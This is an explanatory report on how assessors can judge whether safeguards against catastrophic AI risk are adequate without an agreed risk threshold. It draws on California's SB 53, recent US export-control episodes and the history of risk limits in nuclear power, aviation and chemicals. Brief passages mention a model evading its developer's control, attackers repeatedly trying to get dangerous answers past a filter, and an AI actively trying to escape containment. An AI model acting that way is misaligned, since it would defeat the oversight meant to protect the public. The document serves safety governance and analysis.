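# Judging whether mitigations of catastrophic AI risk are adequate when no risk threshold has been agreed

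## What an assessor is asked to decide, and what is missing

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. The abilities that make such a model useful in a laboratory or a software firm could also help someone carry out a biological attack or shut down a power grid. Some researchers also worry that a future model could escape its developer's control and do large-scale harm on its own. Developers take measures against these catastrophes and have mostly decided for themselves whether those measures are good enough. Legislators and governments now want auditors, research groups and public institutes to examine them too. An assessor is any person or body outside the developer that judges its safety claims or measures.

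An assessor may have to give an adequacy verdict, which is a ruling on whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a particular decision, usually the release of a model. That ruling requires a standard. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have written one down, often as a number, but no legislature or regulator has said how much catastrophic risk from AI society accepts. The standard therefore has to come from somewhere else, and whoever sets it is choosing how much risk other people should live with.

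### Risk and what remains of it

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from international safety standards and leaves out benefits, which are considered later, when someone decides how much risk is worth taking.

Suppose a model knows a great deal of virology. In this example, which uses invented figures, careful analysts conclude that if the company released the model with no protection, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody used it to make and spread a pathogen that killed 1,000 people. The risk includes both the likelihood, 1 in 1,000 a year, and the severity, 1,000 deaths.

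A mitigation is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. The company might train the model to refuse questions about making pathogens more dangerous, or run a filter, a second program that reads each exchange and blocks any that look dangerous. A stockpile of vaccine would lower the severity instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) counts only measures that reduce harm as mitigation. It excludes accepting a risk or shifting it onto someone else, as insurance does, although some management standards count both as "treatment". Residual risk is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place.

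Developers set out how they plan to assess and limit catastrophic risk in a written policy called a safety framework. Many frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger further safeguards. For the virology model, the threshold might be the ability to guide a person with an undergraduate degree in biology through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold instead sets the likelihood and severity of harm above which the developer or regulator does not accept the risk. An example is "no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people".

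Developers rely on capability thresholds because they can test what a model is able to do far more easily than they can estimate how often somebody will use it to do harm. But capability is only a proxy for risk, since a very capable model behind strong safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker one with none. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend setting the risk threshold first, then mapping the steps that lead from a model to a harm, and using that map to work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold and the safeguards that would bring it back under. In 2024 they found companies setting capability thresholds without taking these earlier steps, which left it unclear whether staying within those thresholds kept the risk acceptable.

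A risk acceptance criterion is any rule for deciding whether a risk may be run. A risk threshold is one kind. Koessler and colleagues list others, including using the best available technology and getting the consent of the people affected. The same model can pass or fail depending on the criterion. Suppose the safeguards on the virology model bring the yearly chance down to 1 in 20,000. The model fails against the threshold of 1 in 100,000. It passes if the rule is best available technology, provided nobody has a better filter, but fails if the rule is consent, since nobody asked the public. Koessler and colleagues point out that a choice among criteria may reflect an ethical viewpoint, which the people choosing rarely make explicit.

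### Four questions inside "adequate"

When someone asks whether a mitigation is adequate, they may be asking any of four things:

1. Does the measure exist?
2. Does it work?
3. How much risk is left?
4. Is that amount acceptable?

An assessor can check by inspection whether the filter is in place and running on all traffic, including traffic from the public, business customers and the company's own staff. To test whether it works, skilled people try to get dangerous answers past it and count how often they succeed.

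Estimating the remaining risk from test results is harder than it looks. Suppose the testers find that the filter blocks 95 of every 100 dangerous requests. The risk would fall by 95%, from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 20,000, if each attacker needed one answer and had one try. But an attacker who needs one answer and can try fifty times gets through with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, if the attempts are independent, so the filter hardly changes the risk. If the attacker instead needs ten separate answers and the company bans them at the first blocked request, the probability is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. These results differ only because of the assumptions about the attacker, and evidence about attackers (how many there are, how patient they are, what else they lack) is much scarcer than evidence about filters. The remaining risk is still a question of fact that such evidence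 bears on, even though nobody can answer it well at present.

The last question differs from the others because assessors could agree on every measurement and still answer it differently. Suppose they all put the chance of a mass killing with 1,000 deaths at 1 in 20,000 a year. One assessor multiplies the two figures to get an average of 0.05 deaths a year, compares that with the lives the model may save by speeding up medical research, and approves. Another thinks a mass killing is worse than the same number of deaths scattered over the years, or objects that the people who would die never agreed to the risk and may not benefit. A third finds the figure acceptable but notes that a second filter would halve it for very little money. The assessors can find out the size of the medical benefit and the price of the filter, but they can't determine by testing how to weigh them. Koessler and colleagues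 name three such trade-offs that anyone setting a limit must handle: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of mitigation should count, and what to do about uncertainty in all of it.

In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation first carries out risk analysis, working out likelihood and consequences. It then carries out risk evaluation, comparing the result with criteria it had already fixed at the planning stage. Mitigation continues until the risk is acceptable. Without the criteria, the organisation can still follow the procedure, but it has no stopping point. An assessor can always ask for another safeguard, and a developer can always reply that the existing ones are enough.

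Fact and value cannot be separated completely. If the evidence supports estimates for the virology model from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2,000,000, an assessor who reports a single figure has to decide how cautious to be, which is partly a value judgement. So is the choice to count deaths and not, say, economic disruption. The distinction is still useful because it shows where an assessor's expertise ends. A microbiologist has special authority on whether a filter stops the right questions, but not on whether strangers should bear a 1 in 20,000 risk.

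An assessor who answers only the factual questions, as some might prefer to, leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues observe that a company making a release decision necessarily accepts some level of risk, whether or not it has written down a limit.

### Verdicts without a criterion

Public bodies already ask for judgments of adequacy, although no risk threshold has been agreed. The clearest case in law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, enacted in September 2025. It applies most heavily to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computation. Each must publish and follow a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statute) describing how it approaches ten matters. The fourth is "Reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations"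 when the company decides whether to release a frontier model or use it extensively in-house, according to the copy of the statute in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

The natural standard for judging adequacy is the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, but it sets a severity without a probability. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. An attack that kills 1,000 people is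 far above the 50-person threshold, but a reader can't tell from the statute whether a 1 in 20,000 chance of that attack is "material". The developer defines its own thresholds, and under the Act these are thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities.

In the same list, companies must describe how they use third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks and the "effectiveness" of mitigations, but "adequacy" appears only in the item about the company's own decision to deploy. Read literally, the list has third parties assess how much danger there is and whether safeguards work, while the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

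The gap has a reasonable explanation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the grounds for it, and government bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. This seems a sensible way to learn about the risks. But to rule on whether a safeguard is adequate, an assessor must decide how much risk is too much, which isn't necessary when checking whether a company told the truth about it.

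Koessler and colleagues report that 16 companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies could define those thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors.

In the United States the federal government went further and made a company withdraw its models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI expressly stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used national-security export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing its newest models,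 Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including those inside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). It had widely released Fable, a limited version of Mythos, that same week. An Associated Press story, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline to Comply with Export Controls* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), attributed the company's tight limits on access to Mythos to fears about cybersecurity. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day, according to a notice reproduced on the blog of software developer Simon Willison (2026).

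The government in effect said no and then yes within 18 days, and as far as the public record shows, it published no criterion for either decision. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, wrote in July that the official justification rested on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation. It added that, according to Anthropic, officials had earlier assured the company that the model was safe. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but kept it secret. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's … Licensing System* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

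Officials may well have had a criterion. The Center for American Progress, which sharply criticized the episode, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But outsiders can't tell whether the models, the safeguards or the standard changed between 12 June and 30 June, which also makes the decision useless as a precedent. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at first, on 26 June, and according to Axios it had approval for a broad launch by 8 July. A third developer could learn from this that it needs approval, but not how to get it.

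Britain, by contrast, does a good deal of testing but has no power to rule on the results. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies building the most powerful models, but as Rough (2026) records in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, the government has not brought in legislation and relies on measures such as summits and the testing work of its AI Security Institute. In November 2026 a committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The first was "Missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The lack of independent verification of safety claims is listed separately, in third place. The committee was right to keep the two apart, because a country could have excellent verification and still not know what to do with the results. It also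 noted that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the public and company assessments of a model differ.

The committee was firm that Government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, must ultimately fill the first gap by deciding which risks society should accept and what safeguards they call for. Koessler and colleagues reached much the same view in 2024, calling regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. This is hard to disagree with, because most of the people a pathogen would kill are not the developer's customers and have no say in the developer's framework. However, an assessor still has to report before any government has decided.

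An assessor with no agreed threshold can reach a verdict in several ways. One is to borrow a numerical limit from an older industry such as nuclear power or aviation, or adopt one proposed for AI, and compare the estimated residual risk with it, allowing for uncertainty in the estimate. Another, which needs no fixed limit, is to ask whether the developer has taken every further precaution whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to the safety it would add. The assessor can also ask how much risk the model adds compared with a reference, such as the models already on the market. Alternatively, the developer can submit a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use, and the assessor can look for flaws in that argument. Finally, the assessor can take the developer's own safety framework as the standard and check whether the developer has followed it.

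## How nuclear power, aviation and chemical regulation first set their limits

Assessors can borrow numerical limits from older industries. British nuclear inspectors consider a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for a member of the public. Aircraft certifiers use 1 in a billion per flight hour, and American chemical regulators often aim for 1 in a million over a lifetime. Some limits apply to individual risk, the yearly chance that a hazard kills a given person, and others to societal risk, the yearly chance of accidents that kill many people at once. If one of two identical reactors is on an empty coast and the other is beside a city, someone living at the fence runs the same individual risk at either site, but an accident beside the city could kill far more people.

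Each number also came from an argument about how much danger people should tolerate. An assessor who borrows the number relies on that argument, and some of the arguments are weak.

### American reactors: licences before numbers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build nuclear power stations if the Atomic Energy Commission found that they would give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress never defined adequate protection. It left the meaning to the agency's technical judgement, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress created the NRC in 1974, and it works under the same authority. The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest in deciding what counted as adequate. The 1954 Act required it to encourage nuclear power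 as well as regulate it, according to the NRC's *History*.

In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court read the Atomic Energy Act as requiring a positive finding of adequate protection before a reactor could operate. Reviewers therefore had to decide whether protection was adequate at every plant, without a number to base the decision on.

Early US nuclear regulators relied on engineering rules. In a 1956 letter to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission explained that safety depended on recognising every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactivity, reducing the probability of such accidents to "an acceptable minimum", and containing the consequences of any that still happened. Nobody could yet calculate that probability, so nobody could say whether a plant had reached the minimum. Engineers instead used pessimistic assumptions to calculate an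 upper bound on the harm from certain severe accidents. They also required several layers of protection, an approach they called defense in depth, so that if one layer failed another would hold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concedes that reviewers never directly addressed the question "how safe is safe enough?" or quantified the residual risk they were accepting.

Proposals for numerical limits began to circulate in the 1970s. In 1973 the Commission's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). They counted an accident as serious if its radiation doses exceeded those in the rules for choosing reactor sites. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the agency's panel of expert advisers, gave Congress the same figure but applied it to a much worse accident, comparable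 to the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

Nobody had a method for calculating the risk from the common type of American reactor until the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975. The study traced the chains of failures that could release radioactive material and estimated the probability of each, though critics soon disputed its estimates. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and within weeks the advisory committee asked for numerical goals. It wanted them as yardsticks for engineering judgement, which it expected to remain the main basis for many decisions. A presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry later told the agency to explain more clearly what it considered safe enough.

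The committee produced a trial set of rules in 1980, and much of that work involved social and political choices. Each rule had an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower figure to aim for. The committee based its figures for cancer deaths on a comparison with coal. Estimates at the time were that pollution from generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours in a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people, so the committee set the nuclear limit at 10 deaths for the same output and the goal at 2. It also wanted one large accident to count for more than many small ones with the same total of deaths. For early deaths, it raised the number killed in an accident to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths instead of 1,000.

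Other proposals differed widely. Engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, offered two versions of a societal limit for accidents with a yearly frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor. The limit was 100 eventual cancer deaths per accident under a "balanced risk policy" and 0.1 under an "emphasized risk policy". The reactor was the same in both cases, and the thousandfold difference came entirely from a choice about how strict to be with nuclear power.

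After workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, the NRC issued goals for a two-year trial in 1983 and a final policy in August 1986. The policy had two aims in words. Members of the public should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to make electricity, and not a significant addition to other risks. Two numerical objectives supported these aims:

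- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

An American's chance of dying in an accident was roughly 1 in 2,000 a year. The limit on prompt deaths was 0.1% of that, or about 1 in 2 million a year. The Commission chose 0.1% because it expected that people living near a plant would then have no special concern about it, though it added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many in the industry had argued for 1%. The percentage was therefore a judgement about what risk would not worry people nearby, and the accident statistics supplied only the base it applied to.

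Both objectives limit individual risk, although one of the aims is about society. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective did not depend on the number of people affected, so a plant with a thousand neighbours and one with a million can both meet it. The goals also left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. The Commission said in 1983 that it had no basis for measuring those risks and would do everything necessary to keep them very low. The omission matters to anyone borrowing the figure for AI, because many of the catastrophes in question would begin with a deliberate attack.

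### Why the goals did not decide licences

During the trial period, the Commission kept the goals out of licensing and told its staff to continue judging each plant by whether it complied with the regulations. The 1986 policy allowed the goals to be one factor in a licensing decision but never the sole basis. In 1990 the Commission explained that it had limited their role because risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and because adequate protection had to be determined for each plant at its particular site.

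The NRC's safety goals were for judging its regulations. The NRC presumes that a plant that complies with the regulations gives adequate protection. If the plants built under those regulations turn out, as a group, to be riskier than the goals allow, the regulations need changing. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar indirect use for AI, and note that it is less common in other industries than comparing a risk estimate directly with a limit. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001), Travers, the NRC's executive director, stressed that the policy was not a regulation, though it influenced the guidelines for deciding when existing plants must make safety improvements.

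In its 1990 instructions to staff, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called a yearly chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations, and told them not to impose such subsidiary objectives as requirements. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of several industries, wrongly says the NRC requires operators to demonstrate that they meet this figure.

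The agency's attempt to simplify its goals went badly. The 1986 policy included a guideline that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". The staff worked on a definition for years. By 1993 they had concluded that, at that frequency, any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it stood in for, and the Commission let them stop. Capability thresholds for AI also stand in for a limit on harm, and they could end up stricter or looser than that limit.

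### Britain: a curve, an inquiry and a published limit

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed that the acceptable frequency of a reactor accident should depend on its size, which he measured by the amount of radioactive iodine released. Designers sorted accidents into "credible" ones, which they had to guard against, and "incredible" ones, which they could ignore. Farmer saw no logical place to draw that boundary, so he drew a curve with frequency on one axis and the size of the release on the other. He required the frequency to fall faster than the release grew. An analyst could then plot each possible accident as a point and see whether it lay above the curve.

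British inspectors had no published limit on risk to the public for another two decades. They judged whether an operator had made an adequate safety case, a structured argument that its plant was safe. From 1979 they used published Safety Assessment Principles for reactors to help them do this, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator they belonged to.

The pressure for numbers came from a planning inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed reactor on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, the barrister who ran the inquiry, found differences between the inspectors' principles and the electricity board's design criteria. In his 1986 report he asked the regulator to "formulate and publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk". He also thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that the public had too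 little information to understand the basis of that evaluation. *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (HSE, 1988) opened with his request.

A minister told the House of Lords that HSE had published the document on 4 February as "a contribution to public discussion" (Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, 1988). By late July, according to another parliamentary answer in Hansard, 24 organisations and individuals had sent comments and an expert committee had given advice. A revised version followed in 1992. Comments from 24 respondents are weak evidence of what a country of 57 million people would tolerate.

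HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, explains that the 1992 version divided risk into three regions. A risk is unacceptable above an upper limit and "broadly acceptable" below a lower one. An operator may run a risk between these limits only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For a member of the public, the limits are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. Koessler and colleagues report the same figures from guidance that Britain's nuclear regulator issued in 2020.

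HSE based its upper limit for the public on the one for workers. It took a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year as the most that any large group of workers could tolerate for long, since only exceptionally dangerous occupations exceeded it. For people who had not chosen the danger, it divided that figure by ten, giving 1 in 10,000. A table of everyday dangers from the Institution of Engineering and Technology gives the same yearly chance of dying in a road accident or an accident at home. HSE chose the factor of ten without a calculation, to reflect the view that a regulator should tolerate less risk for bystanders than for employees.

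HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the scheme to other hazards and proposed a limit on societal risk. An accident killing 50 or more people would be intolerable if its estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit came from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to refineries and gas tanks. HSE had studied the danger there in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the authorities had let the plants keep operating after improvements. The remaining risk became the benchmark for what society would tolerate. It could equally be evidence of what officials were willing to leave in place, since the residents never voted on the figure and many couldn't easily have moved.

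### Aviation: where one in a billion came from

Early aircraft had simple systems that rarely affected one another, and regulators wrote rules for individual parts. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, quotes an old code that required guards on chain sprockets to keep the chain from jamming. Certifiers also asked whether a single fault could bring the aircraft down. These methods became inadequate in the 1960s, when automatic landing and then Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, introduced complex systems that depended on each other. A designer could satisfy the rule for every part and still not know how the parts might fail together, so regulators needed to say how unlikely a dangerous combination of failures had to be.

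The Joint Aviation Authorities, a former association of European regulators, set out the reasoning in the JAA's *System Design and Analysis*:

1. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them, or one per 10 million hours. It seemed reasonable that new designs should do no worse, so the limit for all systems together was 10^−6 × 0.1 = 10^−7 per flight hour.
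3. Nobody could check that total without analysing every system on the aircraft together. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely, and shared the total equally. Each condition got 10^−7 ÷ 100 = 10^−9 per flight hour, or one in a billion.

The JAA admitted that it had assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the number back to the British aviation authority's work on Concorde. At first the British authority set only a total limit of one in 10 million for catastrophic failures. It later divided that total by 100 to simplify the work, because analysing every hazard against the total had proved onerous and somewhat impractical. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

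Accounts differ on the accident rate that regulators started from. Vincent gives the worldwide rate in the 1970s as about four per million hours from all causes, which would put accidents caused by aircraft systems at four per 10 million. By his figures, the target of one per 10 million required a fourfold improvement, whereas on the JAA's account it only kept the rate from rising. Regulators could defend the same target either way, which suggests that it appealed to them partly because it was a convenient power of ten.

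The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each failure condition separately, so it is not the chance that an airliner will crash in an hour of flight. If an aircraft had 100 failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, system failures would cause a serious accident every 10 million hours on average. Airlines flying 50 million hours a year would then have about five such accidents a year, even though every aircraft met the standard. Accidents caused by pilots, weather and everything else would add to that total. The FAA states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

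A low calculated probability of failure is not enough for approval. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks it is. Even a calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA's first circular on the subject described numerical analysis as a supplement to its certifiers' judgement, and the agency has kept to that view.

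Aviation's probability calculations leave out some causes of accidents. The FAA does not think it feasible to put probabilities on mistakes by pilots or mechanics. The JAA took the same view of software errors, because nobody can tell how many remain in a program after testing. Certifiers instead look at how carefully the manufacturer specified, built and checked the software. An AI assessor who borrowed aviation's one-in-a-billion limit would be applying it to computer code, which aviation regulators generally don't do. They have kept the limit for the rest of the aircraft because decades of flying under it, together with the other rules, have gone acceptably well, and a new AI model has no such record.

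### Chemicals: how one in a million became "safe"

In 1958, the Delaney Clause barred the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. But no animal experiment can prove that a dose carries no risk. If 100 animals receive a chemical and none develops a tumour, the true risk at that dose could still be as high as 4.5%, at 99% confidence.

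Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute proposed a way to set dose limits for carcinogens in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961). They suggested taking the highest risk consistent with the experimental results and calculating how far it would fall at lower doses, assuming, to be cautious, that it fell slowly. A regulator could then find the dose at which the risk reached some tiny level and treat that as "virtual safety". They gave 1 in 100 million as an example of such a level.

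The FDA needed a figure like this for drugs in animal feed. A 1962 amendment allowed farmers to use a cancer-causing drug if inspectors could find no residue in the meat, but chemists kept developing more sensitive tests. A drug might be legal one year and illegal the next with no change in the danger. In 1973 the FDA proposed that a test need only be sensitive enough to detect residues posing a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million. Its 1977 rule relaxed this to 1 in a million. A court sent the rule back, but the FDA's final version in 1987 kept the 1 in a million figure.

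Chemical regulation's lifetime risk limit of 1 in a million began as a statistician's illustrative figure of 1 in 100 million. No accident prompted it, and nobody derived it from a survey of what the public would accept. It was originally used to tell laboratories when they could stop looking for a chemical. It later became a general definition of acceptable risk, probably in large part because it is round and very small. Spread over 70 years, it comes to about 1 in 70 million a year, so Britain's "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million a year is about 70 times more permissive.

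In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a new limit on workplace exposure to benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level in air from 10 parts per million to 1 without first showing that the old level posed a significant risk. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens wrote for a plurality that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, and that the agency first had to find a "significant" one. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly was not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. Stevens left the agency to decide where to draw the line within that range, which spans a factor of a million.

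The Environmental Protection Agency set its own risk limits in a 1989 rule on benzene emissions from industrial plants. Two years earlier, in another case, a federal appeals court had told the agency to first decide what was safe without considering cost, and then add a margin of safety, for which it could consider cost. The agency decided that a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person was presumptively acceptable. It would then try to bring as many people as possible below about 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account. Britain uses the same two numbers, but for yearly risk.

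### Accidents with many victims, and the protection of Mars

A limit on individual risk cannot capture the difference between scattered deaths and a disaster. Dutch planners faced this when deciding how close houses could stand to chemical works and to depots for liquefied gas. They used an F-N line, which caps the yearly frequency F of accidents killing N or more people and falls as N rises. In the policy that the Dutch government set out in the late 1980s, the line for a single site was

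F = 10^−3 ÷ N²

for accidents with at least 10 deaths. A site could have an accident killing 10 or more people once in 100,000 years, one killing 100 or more once in 10 million years, and one killing 1,000 or more once in a billion years. Whenever the number of deaths goes up tenfold, the permitted frequency goes down a hundredfold. If the planners had cared only about the average number of deaths, a tenfold cut would have been enough. The square in the formula expresses an extra aversion to disasters, much stronger than the American committee's exponent of 1.2.

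At 50 deaths, the Dutch line allows 1 accident in 2.5 million years, while the British HSE's criterion allows 1 in 5,000, a difference of 500 times. Part of the difference comes from the law, since a British operator below the limit must still do whatever is reasonably practicable to reduce risk, while the Dutch came to treat their line as guidance that a local authority could exceed if it gave reasons. Even so, two rich neighbouring countries with similar industries arrived at very different numbers without either making an arithmetic mistake.

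The Dutch limited an individual's risk of death from a new plant to 1 in a million a year. They started with children aged 10 to 14, the group least likely to die, whose yearly chance of death from all causes was about 1 in 10,000. They then allowed a hazardous site to add 1% to that risk. The American nuclear goals also set the limit as a percentage of a group's existing risk, but they use a different group and a different percentage.

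Space scientists have set limits for harms that nobody can estimate with confidence. To protect the search for life on Mars, the international Committee on Space Research recommended in 1964 that the chance of a lander carrying a living microbe there should be below 1 in 10,000, and the chance of an unsterilised spacecraft hitting the planet by accident below 3 in 100,000. Calculating the overall chance of contamination required guessing how likely a microbe from Earth was to grow on Mars, and in the 1980s the committee moved to rules based mainly on the type of mission and its destination.

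Samples brought back from Mars could conceivably carry something dangerous to life on Earth. In 2012, a study group of the European Science Foundation recommended that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle of 0.01 micrometres or larger should be below 1 in a million. The limit applies to the release because nobody knows whether a released particle would do any harm, whereas engineers can test seals and containers. This is perhaps the closest precedent for an AI system that might get out of its developer's control, although an AI system, unlike a Martian sample, might actively try to get out.

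### Can a regulator find out what people tolerate?

Many of these limits rest on some idea of what society already accepts. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, tried to measure this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance between an activity's dangers and benefits through trial and error, so people's preferences could be inferred from accident statistics. For activities such as driving, flying, hunting and using electric power, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the money people spent on the activity or gained from it.

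In Starr's analysis, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. The risk they accepted rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit made eight times the risk acceptable. Starr also thought that people judged other risks against the death rate from disease. He later applied this reasoning to reactors. According to the NRC, in 1981 Starr, by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, proposed an upper limit of 1 death a year per 10,000 people, equivalent to the normally accepted risks of routine living. He suggested a design target of about one-hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everybody.

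The weak point is the assumption that people accept whatever risks they live with. A family beside a chemical works may not know the risk, may be unable to afford to move, or may have objected and lost. The benefits may go to somebody else. Past behaviour may also be a poor guide to what people want now. Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen reworked the statistical comparison in 1975 and found the results very sensitive to how they handled the data.

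For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead surveyed 76 people in Oregon, recruited through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. The participants rated the benefits and risks of 30 activities and technologies, from mountain climbing and handguns to nuclear power, and judged what level of risk would be acceptable for each. They also rated each risk on nine qualities, such as whether it was voluntary, familiar, dreaded or likely to kill many people at once.

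The participants considered most current risks too high. They saw little relation between how risky an activity was and how much good it did, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's view that society has already balanced risks against benefits. But they were willing to accept higher levels of risk from more beneficial activities. The nine qualities could be reduced to two underlying dimensions, which helped predict how much risk the participants would accept for a given benefit.

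Asking people how much risk is acceptable also has problems. The 76 people asked all came from one civic group, so they were not a cross-section of the public. People can tell a researcher that a risk should be lower without facing the higher bills or the loss of something useful that a real cut might bring. They also have little experience with tiny probabilities, so their answers can change with the wording of the question. Few can have a settled view on whether a limit should be 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, yet regulators have had to choose between figures like these.

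### Verdicts came before numbers

Regulators rarely waited for a risk limit before making decisions. They licensed American reactors for decades before the NRC had safety goals, and approved airliners before anyone spoke of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI assessors who have to decide without an agreed threshold are in a similar position, except that the earlier regulators had detailed engineering rules to apply and the legal power to refuse a licence.

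Behrens and Özcan observe that limits and formal risk assessment often arrived surprisingly late, after a conspicuous accident. Their example is US federal dams, which got safety guidelines in 1978 after several dam failures, including the Teton Dam's in 1976. Three Mile Island fits the same pattern. But a planning inquiry prompted the British limits, new kinds of aircraft prompted aviation's, and better laboratory instruments prompted the FDA's, so a government doesn't have to wait for a disaster to set a limit for AI.

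Regulators usually based their numerical limits on risks that people already ran. They still had to choose which risk to compare with and what fraction of it to allow. The NRC chose 0.1% of accidental deaths, and the Dutch chose 1% of deaths among children. This approach also assumes, roughly as Starr did, that existing risks are acceptable. If Fischhoff's participants were right that many of them are too high, a limit based on those risks will be too high.

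Legislators mostly left others to set the limits. Congress wrote "adequate protection" into the law, and officials and their expert advisers later worked out the figures, with some public consultation. California's legislators similarly used the word "material" to define catastrophic risk from AI, but under SB 53 developers, rather than officials, define the thresholds.

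## The numerical limits proposed for AI

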